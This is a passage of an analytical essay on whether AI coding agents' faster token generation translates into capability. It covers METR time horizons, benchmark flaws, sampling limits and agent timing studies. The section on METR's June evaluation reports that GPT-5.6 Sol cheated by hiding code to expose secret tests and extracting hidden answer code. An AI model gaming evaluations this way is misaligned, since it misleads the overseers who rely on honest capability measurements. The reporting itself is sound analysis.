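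The trend is harder to interpret because a tenfold increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

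Leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2024 may come from the tasks. The tasks can't explain all of it, because the horizon grew about twelvefold in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, and all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index offers a rough check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The rule comes from METR's own results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, about four months seems a better estimate of the recent pace than 89 days, which depends on a short period and few models, or seven months, which gives a lot of weight to models from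 before 2023.

### Where METR runs out of hard tasks

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, a form of regularisation, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

Other reasonable choices would lower Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon further. For example, it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

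The human completion times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Allowing for this noise lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 40 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes if METR also leaves out the public tasks. METR calls these adjustments very uncertain, and even the lower value is just inside the original confidence interval.

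The larger problem is that the test set has too few difficult tasks. METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated in a progress report for February. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The result for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound, and the gap between it and the result for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of how fast models improved that spring.

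By June, METR could not settle on a number at all. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent program. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

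| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three readings robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

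METR has since turned to different kinds of tests. To evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks aimed at AI research, including a test of conceptual arguments and a limited version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

On November 20, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, which summarised coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, though the best models' designs had improved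 from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

Most evidence of rapid improvement still comes from tasks whose results a program can check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a METR study from November found AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. That estimate also relied on well-specified tests.

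### What a time horizon leaves out

A model's 12-hour horizon describes tasks that would take 12 hours of serial human labour, not necessarily how long the model works, according to a note published by METR (2026). METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one go and have less to look up, and many also write faster than a human engineer. METR doesn't report how long agents take because the time varies so much with the company running the model and how the agent is set up.

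Running a model ten times faster would leave its time horizon roughly unchanged, as long as the slower version wasn't running into METR's time limit. A rise in the horizon is therefore not itself evidence that agents are getting faster. This separation between capability and speed is useful for the claim that the two multiply, because a forecaster can use the horizon to measure what a model can do and other data to measure how long it takes.

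METR's paid professionals also start each task without prior context, using the same instructions as the model. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who may need much longer than someone who already knows the project. A two-hour task in METR's set might therefore take the engineer who would normally do it half an hour, and Naam cites estimates that the gap could be as much as tenfold.

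The tasks are also much tidier than most work. In its original research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. A change can pass every test and still be too poorly written for a team to accept.

Two AI companies have released data on their own work, which is less tidy than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at its researchers' tasks. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably around two hours in October, whereas Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on METR's tasks in February.

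In OpenAI's figures, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at the same modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Results varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models.

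Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of data. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He finds that these figures differ from horizons inferred from capability indices by factors of 33 and 41. He also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

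The size of the gap depends partly on which figures Naam compares. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, the last it measured before running out of tasks, is about four hours, or 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. If experts who know a project are up to ten times faster than METR's paid professionals, their familiarity could account for most of that difference. But OpenAI's agents in October were presumably using newer models than Mythos Preview, so the true gap is probably wider. Naam's point about slow growth is more troubling for anyone who extrapolates METR's trend, because a constant difference in how people measure tasks would shift the trend line without flattening it.

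### Benchmarks based on real code

Other benchmarks take their problems from existing software projects. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best known of these, gives a model a project's code and a description of a bug, then runs tests to check whether the model has fixed it. Scores rose quickly. Aaron Staley, commenting on tdo's post in the summer of 2025, put the best result at about 75%, up from about 64% when the AI 2027 forecast came out that April. This was still below the forecast, which he said predicted 85% by the end of the month in which he was commenting.

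In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score well below 100%, and one that scored higher might have done so by remembering the expected fix. OpenAI has also found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

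AI developers now cite newer coding tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents tasks to complete through a computer's command line. In September, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this test and on another coding benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. By mid-November, OpenAI was reporting results on FrontierCode 2.0 instead, which makes it hard to track progress between models.

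The November results also show capable models getting cheaper. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task. On a separate test of office work, Astra scored higher than its predecessor while using 22% fewer tokens. If newer models also use fewer tokens for code, they will finish coding tasks sooner on the same hardware.

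### The port of Bun

Benchmark tasks are much smaller than the largest projects agents have taken on. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. One engineer supervised the work, which used about 50 workflows.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines a second for eight hours a day to review them all, so tests and other agents must have done most of the checking.

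Bun was unusually well suited to this because the Zig version had already settled what the software should do, which is much of the difficulty in a new project. To resolve an obscure case, an agent could read the old code or run it. Bun also had extensive tests, so agents could find many of their own mistakes without waiting for a person. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark also relies on existing programs, asking models to recreate them and checking whether the copies behave like the originals.

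A port also divides easily into parts, and agents can translate many files at the same time, so METR would probably not treat the whole project as one enormous task. By METR's definition, each step of a long task depends on earlier steps, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Parts of the port were surely long tasks in this sense, such as tracking down faults that appeared only when the translated pieces ran together, but the line count doesn't show how large those parts were.

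It also doesn't show how good the new code is. Tests catch only the bugs somebody thought to test for, and engineers will have to work on the Rust version to learn how easy it is to maintain. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025, so it has an interest in the port's success.

Writing the final text must have taken only a small part of the 11 days. At ten tokens per line, the port would be about 5.4 million tokens. Amazon claims a top speed of 2,200 tokens per second for Ergo, and a single stream at that speed could produce that many tokens in about 40 minutes.

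## Whether extra speed can be turned into extra capability

To turn extra speed into extra capability, a faster model has to reason more, make more attempts or do more checking in the same time, and the extra work has to make success more likely. If both are true, the faster model is, for practical purposes, more capable.

A faster model gets more done in the same time if generating tokens is most of the job. Whether the extra work raises the success rate is an empirical question that depends on how the agent uses the time and how the result is judged. The argument that speed can be turned into capability also depends on an unstated assumption that running more copies of a slower model at once could not give the same benefit.

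### How much repeated attempts help

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt. If its attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. A model twenty times as fast could make all twenty attempts in the time of one, raising its chance of at least one success in that time from 20% to about 98.8%.

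The formula describes a single task and can overstate success when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 20%, but twenty attempts at each task will solve only about half of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives an upper limit when applied to an average, and that real results reach it only if every task is equally hard. Under fairly mild assumptions about how difficulty varies, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, a result that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also derives. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts.

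On real code, repeated attempts solve far fewer problems than the formula predicts. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to recover from failed bug fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 41.7% of the problems at the first attempt, 52.8% by the second and 70.7% by the eleventh. The formula would have predicted 66% after two attempts and 99.7% after eleven. The model fell short even though it saw its rejected fix and the test output after each failure, which independent attempts don't allow. Its second attempt solved only 19% of the problems the first had failed to solve, since those were mostly the hard ones.

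Running more copies of a model also brings diminishing returns on tasks that are scored rather than marked pass or fail. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 independent copies of a 27-billion-parameter model on each of 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Twenty copies achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement from 100 copies, depending on the task, and fifty achieved 81% to 100%.

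Simple statistics account for much of the gain from taking the best of several attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and going to 100 attempts adds only about one more standard deviation. On a machine-learning task where single copies averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, this predicts a best-of-ten score of about 70, close to the measured 69.1.

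### Picking the right attempt

A correct answer among twenty attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. When nobody can check the answers, the usual method is to take the most common one. Bay and Yearick show that this vote settles within a few dozen attempts. They also show that more attempts make a wrong answer more likely to win if it is the model's most common answer.

Software has an advantage here because agents can run tests, but wrong code sometimes passes them. Suppose again that an agent has a 20% success rate, and that 5% of its wrong solutions pass the tests. Of every 100 attempts, 20 are correct and pass, and 4 are wrong but also pass, so a passing attempt is correct 20 times out of 24. If the agent makes twenty attempts and submits one that passes, its success rate is therefore about 83%, instead of the 98.8% it would reach if the tests caught every wrong solution.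 A thousand attempts would hardly improve on that 83%.

Weak models have a lower ceiling. If the agent's success rate were 5% and the tests accepted the same share of wrong attempts, only about half of the attempts that passed would be correct. The tests would probably also accept a larger share of a weaker model's wrong attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) compared models on two sets of programming problems and found that weaker models more often wrote code that passed the original tests but failed more thorough ones.

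*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, warned that software tests can accept wrong code and reject correct code. Even specialists find good tests hard to write. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes building a coding benchmark whose automatic checker had 28 defects. Of these, 24 made it reject work it should have accepted, and 2 made it accept work it should have rejected. The researchers at first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

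Agents can still gain something without a perfect checker. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem, and a second model predicted the test results without running the tests. Choosing the attempt with the best prediction raised success from 61.4% to 70.8%, close to what a perfect checker would have achieved with the same attempts, even though only about three quarters of the predictions were right. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports similar gains for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, which compared its own attempts in a small tournament. With five attempts per task, its score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Gains of nine or ten points are useful but modest for five to eight times the work.

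### Reasoning and working for longer

An agent can also use all of its extra speed for one long attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models with different token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's separate tests on cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

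On AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million tokens, against about 2 hours with 2.5 million. Twenty times the tokens therefore gave about seven times the horizon. If the relationship is smooth, ten times the tokens would give between four and five times the horizon, equivalent to about ten months of progress at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for these tasks. This may be the best case for converting speed into capability, though it is a rough calculation about cybersecurity, and a slow model with enough time could use the same tokens. AISI also found that newer models generally gain more from a higher token limit than older ones. That would make extra speed more valuable as models improve, so the combined effect of speed and capability would be more than multiplicative.

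The gains don't continue indefinitely. In *SWE-Master*, the model improved as its limit was raised from 25 rounds of action towards 150, but its results levelled off beyond about 125. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a similar plateau at around 140 rounds for a smaller model, and says that agents still working after very many rounds are typically stuck retrying approaches that don't work. Some of these plateaus may come from the test conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the effects of time limits and caps on rounds can be mistaken for limits on the model's ability. *SWE-Master* also limited its model's context to 128,000 tokens.

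More checking can also be wasted. Early in *SWE-Master*'s training, about a fifth of the runs used up their budget, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its fix. In about 24% of those unfinished runs, the agent had already solved the problem.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, followed agents for much longer. They gave four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended tasks in which a program scored every submission. They compared continuing a session with starting again from nothing several times and keeping the best result. For example, the best of ten fresh attempts beats one other attempt ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Several agents initially improved faster than they would have by starting again, so they were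 making good use of what they had learned. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen behind this benchmark.

On one packing puzzle, the agent Kimi Code reached that point after about 38 million tokens. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than one session of 100 million or ten of 10 million. The ratings imply that the three sessions would win about 82% of comparisons with the long one and 89% with the ten short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one idea, which becomes increasingly hard to abandon. Most of the tokens in these sessions were old text that the model reread. One session of 100 million tokens included only about 3 million that the server had not cached.

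Wang and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in progress. On the machine-learning task, doubling a session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. A faster model would have reached 52 sooner and then made equally slow progress.

Liu and colleagues compared agents with contestants in a programming competition that had lasted for days. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly but plateaued within a day, while the ten best contestants kept improving and eventually overtook both. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the humans, because the researchers chose the top finishers, who were less likely to have stopped improving early. Even so, it suggests that giving an agent the equivalent of a week's thinking in an afternoon doesn't yet produce what an expert would achieve in a week.

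### One fast model or 340 slow ones

A chip that generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user produces as much text as 340 copies of the same model running at 50 tokens per second each. The slower copies are just as good for making twenty independent attempts at fixing a bug, and they are probably cheaper because they can share the work of reading the model's weights. Copies are also likely to be plentiful, since a company with enough chips to train a large model can run many copies of it on those chips.

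Extra speed has an advantage over extra copies only in serial work, where each step depends on earlier ones. A chain of reasoning one million tokens long takes about a minute at 17,000 tokens per second and five and a half hours at 50, however many copies are running. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares such work to a hard Sudoku, where extra people mostly wait because each square depends on others, whereas several people could fill in an easy puzzle at once. The paper argues that simulating physical systems and answering mathematical questions are, in general, serial in this way. It acknowledges that this concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may handle most of the cases people meet or give a good enough approximate answer. The paper doesn't prove anything about software engineering, though debugging often has the same serial structure.

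Experiments on reasoning support the distinction. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) found problems about connections in networks where matching one long chain of reasoning takes exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on tasks that require many steps in a row. Letting the model reason before each step helped a lot, while using the same number of tokens for a vote among quick answers helped only slightly.

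The evidence from coding agents is less favourable to serial work, such as retrying with the results of the last failure, where extra speed should help. When Liufu and colleagues allowed two attempts, the original model and one trained in the ordinary way both did better starting afresh than using feedback from the failed attempt. Only the model trained specifically for recovery did better with the feedback.

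Parallel copies can also work together. When Wang and colleagues let ten agents read each other's notes, the team averaged 79.0 points on the machine-learning task, ten points more than the best of ten agents working alone. Sharing notes takes little time because a model reads its input in parallel, so ten copies can follow ten lines of enquiry and then take in all the results almost at once. However, teams of 100 agents did worse than teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both.

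Gwern makes a case for speeding up a single stream of model output. A program that took 1.5 seconds to generate on fast hardware might one day take 10 milliseconds if engineers combined terser programming languages, compressed reasoning and chips built for one model, among other improvements. This is a guess about what physics permits, not based on a working system. Gwern also argues that speed, precision and intelligence can substitute for each other. For example, a crude robot hand can do remarkable things if its controller reacts within milliseconds, and a trader who is slightly faster than everyone else may win most of the trades.

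Those examples depend on rapid feedback or on being faster than an opponent. Neither applies to a developer who has misunderstood what the customer wants, and getting the code in 10 milliseconds will not reveal the mistake any sooner. Gwern doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly, and finds the idea interesting mainly because it shows that human thinking speed is not a natural limit.

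Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* warns against a cruder version of the argument, which infers how fast AI thinks from how fast a chip's clock ticks. A chip does nothing useful in one tick, so AI doesn't think millions of times faster than humans just because the clock ticks about a billion times a second and brain cells signal up to about 100 times. Erdil estimated that a large matrix multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently, and that a typical model needs about 200 of them in a row for each token. At that rate, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens per second. Newer hardware has long since passed this limit, but the warning about clock speeds still holds.

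Erdil also argues that total computing capacity is the better measure of how fast AI thinks. That is reasonable for work that can be divided among copies, but total capacity doesn't show whether one long chain of reasoning takes a minute or five and a half hours. Tokens per second can also mislead, because a token is a small amount of thought. By AISI's estimate, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour. Even if it used only one million, it would have to process 278 tokens per second to finish in the same hour. Agents usually process tokens faster than that, presumably because they read most of them instead of writing them.

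### Small fast models and large slow ones

Developers often have to give up some quality to get speed. For example, removing layers from a model makes it faster but makes its answers worse. Alderson says he stopped choosing his everyday model on intelligence alone once models at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 could handle most of his daily work. He then went back to Opus from the stronger Claude Fable because Fable felt too slow. Before models reached that level, he says, a faster model was not worth the loss in quality because he lost the time it saved redoing broken work.

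A small, fast model's advantage over a slower, more capable one depends on how quickly each attempt can be checked. In a hypothetical case, a large model takes ten minutes per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a small one takes two minutes and succeeds half the time. If tests reliably catch every failure, the large model needs about 11 minutes on average to produce a success and the small one needs 4. If a developer must also spend ten minutes reviewing each attempt, the averages rise to about 22 minutes for the large model and 24 for the small one.

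Gwern's suggestion that ten copies and a judge could match a model ten times the size looks optimistic given the available results. In tests by Liufu and colleagues, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 36.3% of the problems within two attempts, while a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 41.2% with one. A second attempt therefore helped less than roughly doubling the model's size, although fresh attempts would have narrowed the gap a little. *SWE-Master* reached 70.8% with eight attempts, which was still below the 73% to 74% achieved by the best open models in its comparison.

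Small models do better when a program can score every attempt and many attempts are affordable. Wang and colleagues compared teams of ten small agents with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. On the mathematical proof task, a single Sol agent beat a single team, but eight teams scored 52.0 points while five Sol agents, at the same total cost, scored 47.9. Sol's results varied little between runs, so extra runs brought little improvement. The comparison matched cost and gave every agent hours to work, so it doesn't show that the small model was better because it was fast.

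Another option is to have a strong model plan and a fast one carry out the plan. Suppose a job needs 10,000 tokens of planning and 90,000 of routine code. A strong model generating 100 tokens per second would take 1,000 seconds to do everything. If a fast model generating 2,000 tokens per second writes the routine code instead, the job takes 145 seconds, including 100 for planning. Making the fast model even faster could save at most another 45 seconds. The arrangement also fails if the fast model keeps running into decisions the plan doesn't cover. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work to the others, their teams did worse than teams without a manager. But that manager was the same small model as the workers, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger planner would do.

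### Whether harder work uses up the speed

As models become more capable, people give them longer tasks, which need more tokens. Using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates that the number of tokens rises in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and the longest tasks that models can do would then need between four and eight times as many tokens. The 5.5-fold speed-up that Amazon claims for Ergo would offset roughly one year of this growth.

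This estimate could be too low. AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work, and those round numbers imply much steeper growth than the fitted power does. The estimate could also be too high, because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens and parts of a long job can run in parallel.

Larger models also use up extra speed. Under Erdil's square-root rule, a dense model four times the size runs at half the speed on the same hardware. If it also generates twice as many reasoning tokens, it needs hardware four times as fast to answer as quickly as the smaller model.

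Even when the hardest tasks use up all the extra speed, speed still determines how long people wait for them. If 1% of a billion-token job were newly written text and each part depended on the one before, writing it would take more than two days at 50 tokens per second, about 76 minutes at 2,200 and about 10 minutes at 17,000. Tasks that stay the same size finish sooner. A bug fix that needs 100,000 tokens of output takes about 33 minutes to write at 50 tokens per second and 45 seconds at 2,200, even if other people have begun giving their agents longer jobs.

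## How much of a coding agent's time is spent generating tokens

Those times cover only the writing. An agent that fixes a bug also reads files, runs tests and waits for its user, and a faster model does nothing to shorten those parts of the job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. As s grows, f / s approaches zero, so the overall speedup S can never exceed 1 / (1 − f). If generating tokens takes half of an agent's time, even a model that generated them instantly would make the whole job only twice as fast.

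Alderson illustrates this with one turn of an agent's work. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes 40 seconds, the tools 15 and the person reviewing the result 10, for a total of 65. At 250 tokens per second, the model takes 8 seconds, but the tools and the review still take 25, so a model five times faster cuts the turn by only about half, to 33 seconds. At 17,000 tokens per second, the turn would take just over 25 seconds, so this further 68-fold increase in speed would save less than eight seconds.

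Alderson calls his numbers rough, and they are illustrations of the law, not measurements. Several research groups have measured f for real agents and found values from 27% to 98%.

### A record of 4,265 real sessions

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on everyday use. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, collected logs of their own group's work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, covering 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. A session is one continuing conversation with an agent, and a request is one task the user sets within it. On average, the agent called the model 8.8 times and used tools 10.8 times per request.

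Because the logs record when each message, model output and tool result arrived, Zhu and colleagues could work out where the time went:

| Period | Waiting for a person | Generating | Running tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Whole sessions, counting no wait for a person as longer than an hour | 64.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| The agent's response to a request | None | 41.0% | 59.8% |

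Some rows add up to slightly more than 100% because the categories overlap.

If the model generated its output instantly, tools would still take 59.8% of the original response time, so responses would arrive about 1.7 times as fast. A model ten times faster than today's would achieve most of that gain, making responses almost 1.6 times as fast. Even with instant generation, sessions would be only about 3% shorter.

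Requests vary widely around these averages. The average response takes 4.3 minutes, but the median takes 38 seconds, and half of all requests involve no more than 0.3 seconds of tool time. For those requests, nearly all the waiting is for the model. With an instant model, a developer would get many answers almost immediately, but the minority of requests that involve long tool runs would take nearly as long as before.

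The 41% also includes the wait for the first token, because Zhu and colleagues count everything from the arrival of the input to the model's last output. For Codex, they estimate that this wait takes 3.1 seconds per step, after which the model typically writes about 61 tokens per second. An average Codex step has 415 tokens of output, which take about 7 seconds to write, so the wait makes up nearly a third of the model's time per step. If the share is the same for Claude Code, faster decoding alone could make responses at most about 1.4 times as fast.

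But some of what the logs record as tool time is generation. Claude Code has a tool that starts a second agent, which a faster model would also speed up. Tool time also includes waiting, sometimes for minutes, for the user to answer Claude Code's questions. In Codex's logs, 418 hours passed between tool calls and their results, but the tools' own timing accounts for only about 342 of those hours. Zhu and colleagues suspect that much of the rest went on approving commands, manually or automatically. The limit of 1.7 is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

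The results may not apply as well elsewhere. The developers were mostly building and evaluating computer systems for research, which may involve more long experiments than commercial programming, and Zhu and colleagues warn that other organisations may work differently. The most common models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer ones since. A few very long sessions also strongly affect the totals. The median session lasted five minutes and contained a single request, while the longest 1% each stayed open for more than 200 hours.

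### Whether people would answer sooner too

The 92% figure includes all the time before the user's next message, even meals, sleep and work in other windows. Half of these waits lasted less than 1.4 minutes, but the average was almost 47 minutes because some people left sessions open overnight or for days. Capping each wait at an hour gives a total closer to what most people would consider working time. With that cap, an instant model would make sessions about 1.17 times as fast.

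That calculation assumes that people would take as long to reply as they do now, but some would probably reply sooner. A developer who expects an agent to be busy for four minutes may start on something else and come back after fifteen, but would probably stay if the answer were due in ten seconds. If an instant model also halved the time people take to reply, the sessions would run about 1.9 times as fast. Most of that gain would come from people replying sooner, and much less from faster generation.

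The logs aren't enough to determine how likely this is, because the models in them all ran at broadly similar speeds, with medians of about 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token. Nobody in the study had an agent that was ten times faster. With such an agent, reading an answer and deciding what to do next would take as long as before, and review might take longer if the agent produced more code.

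Long waits also slow the agent's next response. The server may discard its cached work on the conversation after about five minutes without activity, and it has almost always done so after an hour. The server must then reprocess the whole conversation before the agent can continue. People who stayed at the keyboard would avoid most of these delays.

The time an agent spends waiting for people matters less when it works for longer on each request. A developer who hands over an afternoon's work and returns when it is finished cares mainly about how long the agent takes, so the split of that time between generating tokens and running tools becomes more relevant.

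### Why other studies find different shares

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the agents' tasks and in what the researchers counted. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code 144 times on bug fixes from SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark. Some runs used Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, and the others used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model running on a local graphics chip. The model took 40–45% of the total time and tools took only 13–24%. Startup took the remaining 31–48%, mainly because each task ran in its own multi-gigabyte container, a sealed-off copy of the software it needed.

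A developer whose project is already open would not face that delay. Excluding start-up time, tools took about 20% of the time in the Haiku runs and 35% in the GLM runs. That leaves about 80% and 65% for the model, compared with 41% in the developers' own sessions.

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's share was even higher. The study also used Claude Code, but with two open models of around 30 billion parameters, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on a server with two Nvidia H100 chips. Across five benchmarks, the model took 71–98% of the time. Tools took at most 18% on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark closest to everyday programming. They took up to 29% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, because agents had to search the web and fetch pages.

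Slow serving can raise the model's share of an agent's time. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, Qwen generated about 30 tokens per second for each agent when 15 agents shared the server. With 25 agents, the conversations no longer fitted in the server's memory, and the speed fell to about 10 tokens per second. But 30 tokens per second is not much slower than the speeds in the developers' logs, so speed probably explains only part of the difference from *TraceLab*. The tasks probably matter more, because a benchmark problem usually comes with a prepared environment and a limited set of tests, whereas developers also ask agents to build large programs and run experiments.

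Tools took most of the time when the tasks required heavy computation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images or predict how RNA folds. One task required them to train a DNA model further before using it. Tools accounted for 54–73% of the time, depending on which language model ran the agent.

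In this study, the smallest Qwen3.5 model was almost 1.9 times as fast as the largest at generating each step, taking 2.4 seconds instead of 4.5. It completed only 18% more steps per minute, because the tools took much of each step. It also split the work into more and shorter steps, so its speedup on a whole task would be less than 18%.

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured search, browsing and database tasks rather than coding. Tools took between 16% and 37% of the time. The lowest figure was for the database tools, which the researchers had given an artificial two-second delay. They cite another study in which tools took 35–61% of the time.

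The last column of this table applies Amdahl's law to each result, on the assumption that generation becomes instant and nothing else changes.

| Study | Work | Share of time in the model | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' own requests | 41% | 1.7 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Bug fixes, including start-up | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks on open models | 71–98% | 3.5 to 50 times |
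| Wiedmann and colleagues | Running scientific models | 27–46% | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
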